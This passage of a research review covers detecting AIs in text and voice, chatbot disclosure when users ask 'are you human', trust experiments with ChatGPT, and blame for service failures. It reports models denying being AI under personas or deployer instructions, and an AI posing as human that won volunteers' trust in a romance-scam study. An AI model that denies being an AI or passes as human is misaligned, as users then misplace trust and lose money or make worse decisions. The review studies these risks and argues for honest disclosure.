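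Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with GPT-5.2. They expected judges to do well, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, with 3 undecided. The model wrote its own role prompt from a description of the experiment, so the result does not depend on a researcher's skill at writing a convincing teenage persona. With only 36 games, the judges' true success rate among decided verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

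The Finnish judges gave 178 reasons in all, one after each question. Thirty of the 36 judges relied at least once on slang, grammar or typing errors, and verdicts based on these cues were wrong more often than right. One judge took a missing comma and a casual word form as signs of a human writer. Judges did better when they probed the known weaknesses of language models, although the evidence for this is borderline. They also did slightly better than chance when they looked for memories, feelings and personal tastes. This partly conflicts with the American finding that questions about human experience were among the least effective. The difference may be due to the format, since the Finnish judges compared two written answers to the same question instead of holding two live chats.

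The wording of the chats does contain usable evidence. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave detection software 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The original human judges had been correct on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was correct on 89%. When a persona prompt was used, accuracy fell from 69% to 40% for the humans and from 96% to 59% for the language model Claude Opus 4.6, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. A persona apparently changes what a reader notices without removing the statistical patterns that GPTZero detects.

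A customer could paste her chat into a detector, but she has no human conversation to compare it with. GPTZero was 77% accurate when it had to classify single conversations. The machines tested were also older than the best detectors, which may have made them easier to catch. GPTZero was only 59% accurate on ELIZA, even though ELIZA is easy to spot, because ELIZA's rules leave different traces from those of a language model.

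### Voices

People recognised machines more often in speech than in text, at least in 2025. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 people in short conversations with nine systems that listen and reply in speech. In an online game, 397 players listened to recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They took the nine systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems made sense and remembered what had been said, but their speech was too regular in rhythm, stressed the wrong words, and rarely included an "um" or an audible breath. Players who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, and those who knew it least were right 64% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's text games, by contrast, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. The last judgements were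 made in September 2025, so newer voice systems may do better.

A single voice clip is harder to judge than a conversation. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. About 80% of the time, they thought a cloned voice and the original belonged to the same person. This is compatible with the results for conversation, since a system may sound human for a sentence and still respond oddly over a minute. Li and colleagues also had synthetic voices read scripted dialogues, and the voices passed as human more often than most of the live systems did.

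Most listening tests use short, neutral clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, while a fraudster on a real call tells an urgent story. The tests also tend to use strangers' voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone who knows the speaker well, such as a romantic partner.

There is a little evidence on whether people can tell someone they know from an AI imitation in text chat. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of private messages. In 20 rounds, friends and colleagues chatted with both the researcher and the system, and 13 picked the right one. In another 10 rounds, the system and a friend both imitated the researcher, and 7 judges picked the system over the friend. Neither result differs significantly from guessing,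 but with so few rounds, a real ability to recognise a friend could easily have gone unnoticed.

Practice seems to help only a little. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes a public listening game that revealed the answer after each clip. Accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than fifteen, though some of this gain may come from poor players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at telling AI voices from human ones.

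### Suspicion outside the laboratory

Every judge in these tests was looking for a machine, and in the three-party games the judge knew that one of the two partners was a machine. Few people are so watchful in daily life. According to *Are you an AI?* (2026), clients of a crisis counselling service suspected AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. People who aren't looking for a bot won't type random letters to test for one, so the tests probably overstate how often people would notice a bot. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones concludes that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

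Judging a conversation without asking questions is closer to what people do when they read a forum thread. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports an experiment in which new judges read transcripts of other people's Turing tests and judged GPT-4 more human than the actual humans.

However, the most convincing machines in these games had instructions to deceive and a persona to help them do it. A shop's support bot usually has no instructions to use slang or feign ignorance, and many customers will recognise it at once. Jones and Bergen's 73% is therefore better evidence of what a deployer could achieve than of what ordinary support bots do.

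Telling people to be more suspicious has a cost, because they will also suspect humans. Suppose that a member of an online forum flags 60% of the bots she meets and 30% of the humans, and that 10% of her counterparts are bots. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 counterparts, 100 are bots, and she flags 60 of them. The other 900 are human, and she flags 270. Only 60 of her 330 accusations are right:

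(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.18

So when 10% of her counterparts are bots, 82% of those she accuses are people. Human crisis counsellors have faced such suspicion and had to assure clients that they are not AI. In a typical laboratory test, where half the counterparts are bots, the same judgement would make two thirds of her accusations right. With 10% bots, she makes 310 mistakes per 1,000 counterparts, compared with 100 if she never accused anybody. She may still be right to accuse some of them, because missing a swindler may be far worse than offending a stranger.

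Real listeners come close to this invented judge. Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players and compared them with those from a similar game in 2021. Players recognised 73% of fake voices in 2021 and 71% in 2026. But their accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%, so by 2026 they were calling more than a third of real recordings fake. If one voice in ten were fake, the share of "fake" verdicts that were correct would have fallen from 23% to 18%. Growing distrust is a plausible explanation, but the 2026 game used different recordings, some from collections that did not exist in 2021, and this may account for part of the drop.

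Suspicion was even less reliable in the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, because participants took human teammates for AI almost as often as they recognised AI ones. At those rates, if one teammate in ten were an AI, a verdict of "AI" would be right about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for picking a teammate at random.

In the boots example, 60% of agents called Alex are bots, so an accusation is more likely to be right. If the customer is as good a judge as the forum member and Alex strikes her as a bot, the chance that Alex is one rises from 60% to 75%. If Alex strikes her as human, it falls to 46%. At the original stakes, reading the returns policy is worthwhile only once that chance reaches 83%. She therefore relies on Alex in both cases, and her ability to detect bots, though real, doesn't benefit her.

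### Asking outright

"Yes, I'm an AI" is much better evidence than a hunch about style, because human employees have little reason to say it. But it only helps if people ask and bots answer truthfully.

Many people don't ask whether they are talking to an AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people from 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Others asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), proposed a video call or tried to trip up the software, and 37% contained no explicit test. Direct questions were least common in the scenarios that involved deception. In dating chats, this may be because the question would insult a genuine match.

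An earlier evaluation at the same institute, *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), tested whether bots answer truthfully when asked if they are human. The researchers put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six models in text. They varied the instructions a deployer might give the model in 35 ways and repeated each combination ten times, which made 7,000 text cases for each model. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, could also take spoken questions. Six synthetic voices read these out, which brought the voice cases to 42,000. Another copy of GPT-4o sorted the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. An answer counted as disclosure only if it plainly stated that the counterpart was an AI, so evasive replies, such as one model's that the question was "kinda deep for me", did not count.

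With default instructions to be a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, but EVI did so much less often. When the instructions gave the model a simple role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, disclosure fell below half for most of the text models, even though they had not been instructed to hide that they were AI. A shop that names its bot Alex and gives it a friendly personality could therefore unintentionally end up with a bot that claims to be human. Deployers can also deliberately suppress disclosure through their instructions, and a simple counter-instruction did not reliably restore it.

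Voice had an inconsistent effect on disclosure. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI showed no steady pattern. *RealityTest* later found that all four models it tested in both forms disclosed slightly less often in speech. The benchmark's spoken questions were recordings of real people and differed from the written ones, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the voice itself.

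*RealityTest* covers 17 text models and 6 speech models, using questions that people wrote or spoke in five languages. The models played roles such as a bank's support agent or an AI companion, under instructions that did not mention disclosure. When asked directly, text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Google's models were among the least likely to disclose in both text and speech. Anthropic's ranged from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict how often it will disclose.

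The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% versus 18% in text, and 37% versus 10% in speech). Someone who gets an evasive answer might therefore try rephrasing the question. Models disclosed less often when playing a part in a deception than when serving customers, and people are least inclined to ask in deceptive settings.

To calculate what the customer would gain by asking whether Alex is a bot, we assume that employees never claim to be bots, and we count an evasive reply as a denial. Before she asks, the chance that Alex is a bot is 60%. If Alex admits it, she reads the policy, which saves her 0.25 on average. If Alex denies it, she relies on Alex's answer without reading the policy, as she would have done if she hadn't asked. The disclosure rates below are the two extremes from *RealityTest* and an invented rate between them.

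| Share of bots that admit it when asked | Chance that Alex is a bot after a denial | Average saving per chat |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 58% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 43% | 0.08 |
| 92% | 11% | 0.14 |

If every bot admitted to being one, she would save the full 0.15 that knowing whether Alex is a bot is worth to her. If only 8% do, she learns almost nothing from a denial. False denials do more damage when the stakes are higher. She would then have read the policy if she hadn't asked, but a bot that persuades her it is human stops her from doing so.

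### Building disclosure into the model

Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train models to say clearly that they are AI whenever a user directly asks. They say the laws that require disclosure give little guidance on what it should look like in a live conversation. They compare their proposal with two other approaches. One is a notice in the interface, such as a label above the chat or a recorded announcement. A deployer can leave the notice out, a phone call has no screen for a label, and users may stop noticing it. The other is a technical trace, such as a watermark (a hidden signal in generated audio or text). This may help an investigator afterwards, but checking live speech is still difficult, and the user has to know that the checking tool exists.

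If developers trained models to disclose that they are AI when asked, the disclosure would work in a chat window, on the phone and in any app a deployer builds. It would also still allow role-play. Gausen and colleagues distinguish the system's identity from its role, so a companion app could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you human?". Users could enjoy the fiction and still get a straight answer as soon as they became unsure.

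They rejected a fixed code word that would always make an AI identify itself. Inexperienced users would not know the word, it would work better in some languages than others, and anyone trying to remove the safeguard would know what to target. They prefer to reward honest answers during training, even when the model is instructed not to give them, so that it learns that instructions can change its style but not its honesty about being an AI. Filters that detect the question and block false answers could also help. Developers already use all these methods for other safety purposes, and the high default rates suggest that models can learn the behaviour.

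Their claim that deployers could not remove such disclosure is too strong. In their own tests, instructions easily overrode it in current models. Better training may fix that, but some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with them can retrain the model to remove the disclosure. The proposal would therefore do more to prevent accidental deception by shops than deliberate deception by scammers, although it would make scams somewhat harder.

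It also relies on the user to ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that people may never think to ask in the most dangerous cases, such as when a parent hears a cloned voice of their child begging for ransom money. They hope public campaigns will make the question more common, and they want to keep labels for people who don't ask.

When a person and an AI share the work, even an honest answer can mislead the customer. An employee who sends AI-drafted replies can truthfully say she is human. The customer may then rely on a promised refund without checking the returns policy, even though the AI wrote the promise.

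## Experiments on trust when people know, doubt or mistake the counterpart's identity

When an employee sends replies that an AI wrote, the customer is in a sense dealing with both. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement, in which ChatGPT could make decisions for a person who kept the winnings. Unlike most trust experiments, this one left some participants unsure whether their partner was a human or an AI.

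### Playing against a human, ChatGPT or an unknown partner

The experiment had 3,552 participants, whom the researchers recruited online in the UK. Of these, 2,905 played five short games for points that could later turn into money. The other 647 tried to pick out ChatGPT's decisions, and mostly failed unless they also read the reasons given for them. The games are standard ones in economics:

- Trust game: a sender has 5 points and may send 2 of them to a receiver. The researchers triple these to 6, and the receiver decides how many of the 6 to give back.
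- Prisoner's dilemma: two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 5 points each if both do and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8.
- Stag hunt: both players get 8 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. A lone cooperator gets 1 and the other player 5, so nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates.
- Coordination game: both players pick one of five planets, and get 5 points each if they pick the same one and 2 each if they don't.
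- Ultimatum game: a proposer offers a share of 10 points to a responder, who has set a lowest acceptable offer. If the offer is below it, both get nothing.

In every pair, ChatGPT could decide in place of one player. In one version of the experiment, chance determined whether it did, and in another, the player chose whether to hand over the decision. In both of these open versions, the other player gave two answers, one that would count if the human decided and one that would count if ChatGPT did. In the hidden version, players could also hand over their decisions, but the other player gave only one answer, without knowing whether a human or ChatGPT would decide.

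The table shows how people played in the open versions, and what ChatGPT did when it held the partner's role.

| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT | ChatGPT as the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sends the points | 74% | 62% | Gave little back |
| Trust game, points given back (of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 | Often sent the points |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperates | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
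| Stag hunt, cooperates | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination game, picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | Rarely picked it |
| Ultimatum game, offer (of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 | Accepted lower offers than people did |
| Ultimatum game, lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 | Made higher offers than people did |

The researchers combined the seven decisions into an index of their effect on payoffs. In the version where chance decided, the index was 0.69 towards humans and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, calculated the loss by matching people's decisions with each other's, leaving out ChatGPT's own moves. Two people who each believed they were playing against ChatGPT would earn 6% fewer points on average than two who knew they were playing against a human.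 The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

Players who did not know whether they faced a human or an AI behaved much as players did towards known humans in every decision of every game, and their index was 0.71. A rough 95% interval for the effect of not knowing, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a fall of 0.005 to a rise of 0.037, so a fall as large as the one for known AI is unlikely.

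This is odd, because the players expected others to use ChatGPT in secret, and people did hand over 41% of their decisions to it when delegation was hidden. If players had weighted their behavior toward humans and toward AI by these odds, their index would have been about 0.59 × 0.69 + 0.41 × 0.65 = 0.67. They seem instead to have ignored the possibility of an AI until somebody confirmed it.

Secrecy had only a small effect on delegation, since people still delegated 38% of decisions when the other player would know. The rate varied more between games. When delegation was hidden, people let ChatGPT decide whether to send the points in the trust game 55% of the time, but let it play the stag hunt only 28% of the time. People who delegated did not have to justify their choice in writing, so these rates may overstate how much they wanted ChatGPT's judgement.

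Part of the difference in results between known and unknown partners may come from how the researchers asked the question. In the open versions, players answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which can lead people to make the two answers differ. In the hidden version, they gave a single answer, and nothing in the question drew attention to ChatGPT.

### Whether ChatGPT deserved less trust

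The players got no feedback between games, so they never learned how ChatGPT behaved. Its actual behavior justified their caution in some games but not in others.

The stag hunt is the clearest case of undertrust. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 1 + 7*p* points on average and holding back earns 4 + *p*, so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above one half. ChatGPT always cooperated, so each of the 30% who held back earned 3 points less than they would have by cooperating, and reduced the earnings of the person ChatGPT represented by 7 points.

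People were right to be warier of ChatGPT in the trust game. A player who sends 2 points gains only if more than 2 come back. People returned about 2.5 on average, but ChatGPT returned little, so even the 62% who sent it points may have been too many.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret because cooperation is a poor measure of trust. A selfish player who is sure that the partner will cooperate should defect and take 8 points instead of 5. People who defected against ChatGPT may have distrusted it, or they may have trusted it to cooperate and taken advantage of that. The questionnaire gives some support to both explanations. Players rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and they also said they cared less about equality when an AI made the other person's decision. That person still received the money, so people who openly use an AI may be worse off because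 of how others react to it.

ChatGPT's generosity often outweighed this loss. Although people treated ChatGPT worse, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game were higher when it was involved. Average payoffs were lower in the coordination game, where ChatGPT seldom made the popular choice.

Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough and should be accompanied by measures to increase public trust, such as independent testing. The stag hunt results support this, but the trust game results support a different conclusion. People who knew they were facing ChatGPT in the trust game had good reason to keep their points, and raising their trust would have lost them money. However, the version of ChatGPT tested dates from early 2023, and a current model might well give more back.

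### A penalty that survives experience

Players might drop such prejudices once they see how a machine behaves. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Each of the 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, either another person or a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished repeated defection. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was human and misinformed the rest.

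People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bots and 41% with other humans. But cooperation fell by about ten percentage points when people knew their partner was a bot, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage. Cooperation was highest with bots that people took for humans. Each participant saw only one label, so the gap can't be due to answering two questions side by side. This makes it less likely that that format explains all of Dvorak and colleagues' result.

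The bias was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted through the game, even though players could watch the bot cooperate. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot as a human, but this made no difference. The bots also adapted to their partners. A bot whose partner knew what it was lowered its payoff estimates, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People's low expectations may therefore have helped cause the behaviour they expected.

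*When Trust Collides* (2025) found much the same with newer technology. All the partners were AI agents, but people cooperated more with those described as human than with those described as language models or simple rule-based programs. They also took longer to decide when they thought the partner was human.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), all 2,234 players were human, but the screen presented some of them to their opponents as AI. Players did not know whether the others saw them as human or AI. Groups of three bargained over 12 points for ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split without the third. In groups with both labels, players who appeared as AI earned about 18% less per round than those who appeared as human.

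"AI" players were left out of the final deal only slightly more often than "human" players. They were included in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for "human" players. Most of the gap between the two groups came from worse terms for "AI" players in the deals that included them. When human-labelled players made their opening proposals to one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap showed little sign of closing over the ten rounds. It was also about as large when the AI supposedly acted for a human as when it acted for itself, although the data don't rule out a modest difference.

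Because the players labelled as AI were real people, the experiment also measures what someone loses by being mistaken for a machine. A forum member wrongly suspected of being a bot may lose other people's trust in the same way. However, the labels were explicit, and only 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted them. A mere suspicion that somebody is an AI might harm that person less.

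Researchers call this pattern the "machine penalty", and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding, though rewards and punishments can reduce the penalty. It did not appear in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), where players saw only anonymous totals for their group, and the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation but the partner's label did not. Godazgar and colleagues cite other studies in which the penalty shrank or disappeared when the AI acted fairly or the players shared a norm of cooperation. People may rely on the label mainly when they have little other information, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the 50 rounds in the 2019 experiment gave players plenty of other information.

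### Suspicion of real people

The researchers decided who appeared as an AI in these games, but in ordinary life people form their own suspicions and sometimes suspect humans of being AIs. Jakesch, French and colleagues studied such suspicion in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), using profiles of Airbnb hosts. People had written every profile, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written some or all of them.

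In the first experiment, two groups rated the same ten hosts for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 100. One group believed the hosts had written all the profiles, and the other believed an AI had. The average rating was 66.6 in both groups. Believing that every host used AI apparently did not make people trust the hosts less.

The result changed when participants believed that some profiles were written by people and others by AI. The more they suspected that an AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. Jakesch and colleagues named this the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. On its own, this correlation could also arise because readers who already dislike a host are quicker to call the profile artificial.

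To deal with this, the researchers ran another experiment with profiles that earlier readers had found especially human-like or especially AI-like. They randomly assigned 208 participants to four groups. The averages below are calculated from the published regression.

| What participants believed or did | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Believed that hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 |
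| Believed in a mixture, saw no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Believed in a mixture, saw a label on each profile | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Believed in a mixture, judged who wrote each profile before rating the host | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Participants lost trust only in hosts whose writing fitted a stereotype of AI, though these hosts were as real as the others. Ratings of the human-like profiles did not fall in any group. Participants took personal details and a colloquial style as signs of a human, and lists of irrelevant facts as signs of a machine.

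The loss of trust was small among participants who saw no labels, whose situation was closest to browsing a website today. They rated the AI-like hosts less than one point lower than people who suspected nothing did. Most of the change in that group came from higher ratings for the human-like hosts. The AI-like hosts lost the most, nearly five points, when participants first had to judge who wrote each profile. The differences between the three mixed groups could be due to chance, but it makes sense that actively looking for artificial profiles would reduce trust more than just knowing that some might be artificial. Players in the hidden version of Dvorak and colleagues' experiment also knew that ChatGPT might be involved, but nobody asked them to guess when.

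Jakesch and colleagues measured ratings, not bookings, so it is unclear whether a difference of a few points would affect a host's income. Their participants also had to imagine a technology that hosts now use. Jacobs reports in *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI* that AI systems answer guests' questions and even handle disputes for some Airbnb hosts, and that guests often aren't told.

Later studies have found the replicant effect in several other settings. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists chats, online dating and email among them, and asks whether some social groups attract more suspicion than others. In the email study, trust fell further the more of the message an AI had supposedly written. By contrast, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports a null result. It notes that Airbnb is a business platform, where people may react to AI differently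 than they do on social media. Guests have money at stake and know little about the host, so even a weak sign of laziness may reduce their trust. One of Jakesch and colleagues' participants wondered what else a host who used AI would be lazy about.

### When people take the AI for a human

If an AI label lowers trust, people should trust an AI more when they mistake it for a human. Experiments on persuasion give mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. A language model then argued against it in a short chat, using facts and evidence. The researchers introduced the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a human-like style.

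Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the introduction nor the style made a significant difference. A Bayesian comparison favoured a model without these factors by more than 500,000 to one, although that figure is partly due to the penalty for the rival model's six extra terms.

The word "expert" does not strictly mean a human, and it only partly disguised the AI. In their closing comments, 45% of the people in that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change was similar whether people thought they had talked to a human or an AI. People were not randomly assigned to these beliefs, so the comparison can't prove that identity was irrelevant, but it makes it less likely that the study missed a large effect because the disguise failed.

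*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* used a similar method for theories about COVID-19, with a different result. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points under the AI label and about 13 under the human label. The researchers had expected people to be more open to correction from a machine because they would not lose face in front of it. People also found the supposed human more neutral and less threatening to their freedom. The human label described the counterpart as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so the advantage did not depend on presenting the human as an expert on the disease.

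The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the topic is their own health, and that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative since the earlier experiment. Either explanation could be true, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which. In both experiments, the chatbot changed people's minds under either label.

Persuasion of this kind also requires less trust than many everyday exchanges. A chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory gives reasons, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. When Alex promises a refund by Friday, the customer has only Alex's word, so the speaker's identity ought to matter more to her than it did to Boissin and colleagues' participants.

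In a romance scam, a stranger builds an emotional bond with a victim by text message before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an AI. At the end, the volunteers filled in standard trust questionnaires, and each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

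The volunteers trusted the AI more overall. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not significant for reliability. They sent the AI most of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". When asked to install an app, 46% installed the one the AI suggested and 18% the one the human suggested.

With 22 people, those percentages amount to about ten and four installations, and ten others had dropped out before the end. The two partners recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been less persuasive than an experienced swindler. Installing a harmless app during a university study also takes much less trust than handing over savings. The result is good evidence that an AI can hold people's trust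 for a week while they believe it is human, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a criminal would.

Some volunteers had moments of doubt, but unlike Dvorak and colleagues' players, they had not been told that their partner might be an AI. The volunteers' trust rested on a false belief. It was also badly calibrated, because it grew out of attentive conversation, which is weak evidence of whether a partner's requests are in one's interest.

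### How typical the results are

A single experiment's result may depend on an unusual game or sample. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to artificial and human partners of similar ability. They could pool 146 of the studies, which contained 468 separate results. The paper is an earlier version of the meta-analysis that found that appearance explains part of the dislike of artificial agents. The table gives some of the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative number means a weaker response to the artificial partner.

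| Response to the partner | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding to moral standards | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Assigning responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |

People are clearly less generous to machines, but on average they trust them about as much as they trust humans. Dvorak and colleagues found that trust fell too, from 74% to 62% in the trust game. On the same scale, that is a drop of about 0.26, which is outside the interval for the average. Results vary considerably across studies of trust, so one such result is not very surprising, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the typical size of the effect.

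The comparison goes the other way for generosity. The lower offers in Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game amount to an effect of only about −0.2, much smaller than the −0.65 that Zhou and colleagues found for helping and sharing. This may be because a real person received ChatGPT's share. Godazgar and colleagues cite evidence that people bargain more kindly with an AI when they understand that a human benefits, though they found little sign of this among their own players.

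The figure for responsibility comes mostly from online studies in which people imagined an interaction, where the difference was −0.63. In the three laboratory studies with live interaction, it was −0.19 and not significant. People may judge an imagined AI differently from one that has just let them down.

The pooled studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so most of the machines in them were less capable than current language models. The studies also compare artificial partners with human ones, so the meta-analysis has no average for partners whose identity people do not know. Dvorak and colleagues' hidden version remains the main evidence on such partners.

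### Why people might treat an unknown counterpart as human

Ignoring whether a counterpart is a human or an AI may be sensible. In the stag hunt, cooperating was the better choice against both humans and ChatGPT, so a player who could not tell them apart lost nothing by ignoring the question. Being polite without knowing who is on the other side can also be sensible, if being cold to a person is worse than being warm to a program.

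The trust game is less clear. If ChatGPT makes 41% of the receivers' decisions and human receivers give back 2.55 points, the sender gets an average of 0.59 × 2.55 + 0.41 × *r*, where *r* is what ChatGPT gives back. This exceeds the 2 points at stake only if *r* is above about 1.2. The players did not know *r*. Those who sent their points anyway may have guessed well, or may have done what they always do with strangers.

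Habit would explain why their behaviour did not move towards the blend of 0.67. People have spent their lives talking to other humans, and may need an explicit statement before they change their behaviour. But a cautious reasoner who thought hidden delegation was rare would have behaved the same way, and the questionnaire measured only roughly how common the players expected it to be.

At the original stakes, the customer who returned the boots is right to rely on Alex whether she assumes Alex is human or allows for the 60% chance of a bot, so an observer couldn't tell whether she was relying on Alex out of habit or had considered the risk. If an error costs her 25 instead of 15, relying on a human still makes sense, because the expected loss is 1.25 and a check costs 2. But with a 60% chance of a bot, the expected loss is 2.75, so she should read the policy. If she treats Alex as human out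 of habit, she loses an average of 0.75 more per chat than if she checked.

This habit of trusting by default can also be exploited, particularly by someone who raises the stakes after winning a person's trust. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers complied with an AI that they took for a person, but they had been told that both partners were people, so the result can't show how much people would trust by default when in real doubt. An experiment could test this by telling players that the chance of an AI partner is 10%, 50% or 90%, and by varying how much they stand to lose. A sensible player would become less trusting at some point as the odds or stakes rose, while one who trusts out of habit would continue until told outright that the partner was an AI.

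## Experiments on who gets the blame

When the refund does not arrive, the customer could blame Alex, the shop, the company that developed the software, or herself for not reading the policy. Researchers have studied such judgements mostly by describing a mistake and asking people how much each party was at fault. Most of the apparent contradictions in the results can be explained by which parties participants could blame and how much the AI seemed to decide for itself.

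### Failures in customer service

Customers tend to blame a firm more when a machine fails them than when a human employee does. Leo and Huh (2020), in *Who gets the blame for service failures?*, found that people held a robot less responsible for a service failure than a human employee, and held the firm more responsible. Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, found that customers also blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them than when a human agent did, because they thought the chatbot had no intentions and no control over what happened.

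A shop may therefore have something to lose by admitting that Alex is a bot, because customers would otherwise blame some mistakes on a careless employee. The shop could also make the bot seem more human. *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* reports two experiments in which customers dealt with a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that did not look human. The less human the agent was, the more customers held the firm responsible for the failure. Pavone and colleagues similarly suggest that humanlike visual cues may reduce the blame on the company. These results give some support to Danaher's worry that companies have a reason to build machines that attract blame.

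However, an obvious machine has one advantage for the firm. When somebody corrected the mistake, customers gave more of the credit to the firm if the agent was a robot, and more to the agent if it was human.

People may be hostile to a firm partly because it uses a bot, whether or not the service fails. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes a study by Castelo in which humans or chatbots served people at coffee shops, hotel booking agents and phone companies. The researchers told some participants that their chatbot was human, which helps to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the service. Bots put customers off even when they worked as well as humans, and customers were less willing to return to the firm or recommend it. The study measured opinions of firms, not blame, but it suggests that a firm with a bot starts at a disadvantage. An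 experiment on failures should therefore include a successful service for comparison.

How a company describes its AI might also affect who gets the blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose bad medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version described the program as an agent that "made an error", and the other as a tool. On average, students rated the company's responsibility at 71 out of 100, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 42.

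According to the statistical model, students held the company less responsible when the story treated the AI as an agent. But the simple average was slightly higher for the agent version (72) than for the tool version (69), so this is weak evidence that companies can avoid blame by describing their AI as an agent. The most common rating of the AI's own responsibility was 0, followed by 50 and 100, which suggests that people disagree about whether software can be responsible at all. The quarter of students with the least experience of AI rated its responsibility at 60 on average, and the quarter with the most rated it at 34.

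### More blame than the user, less than a human in the same role

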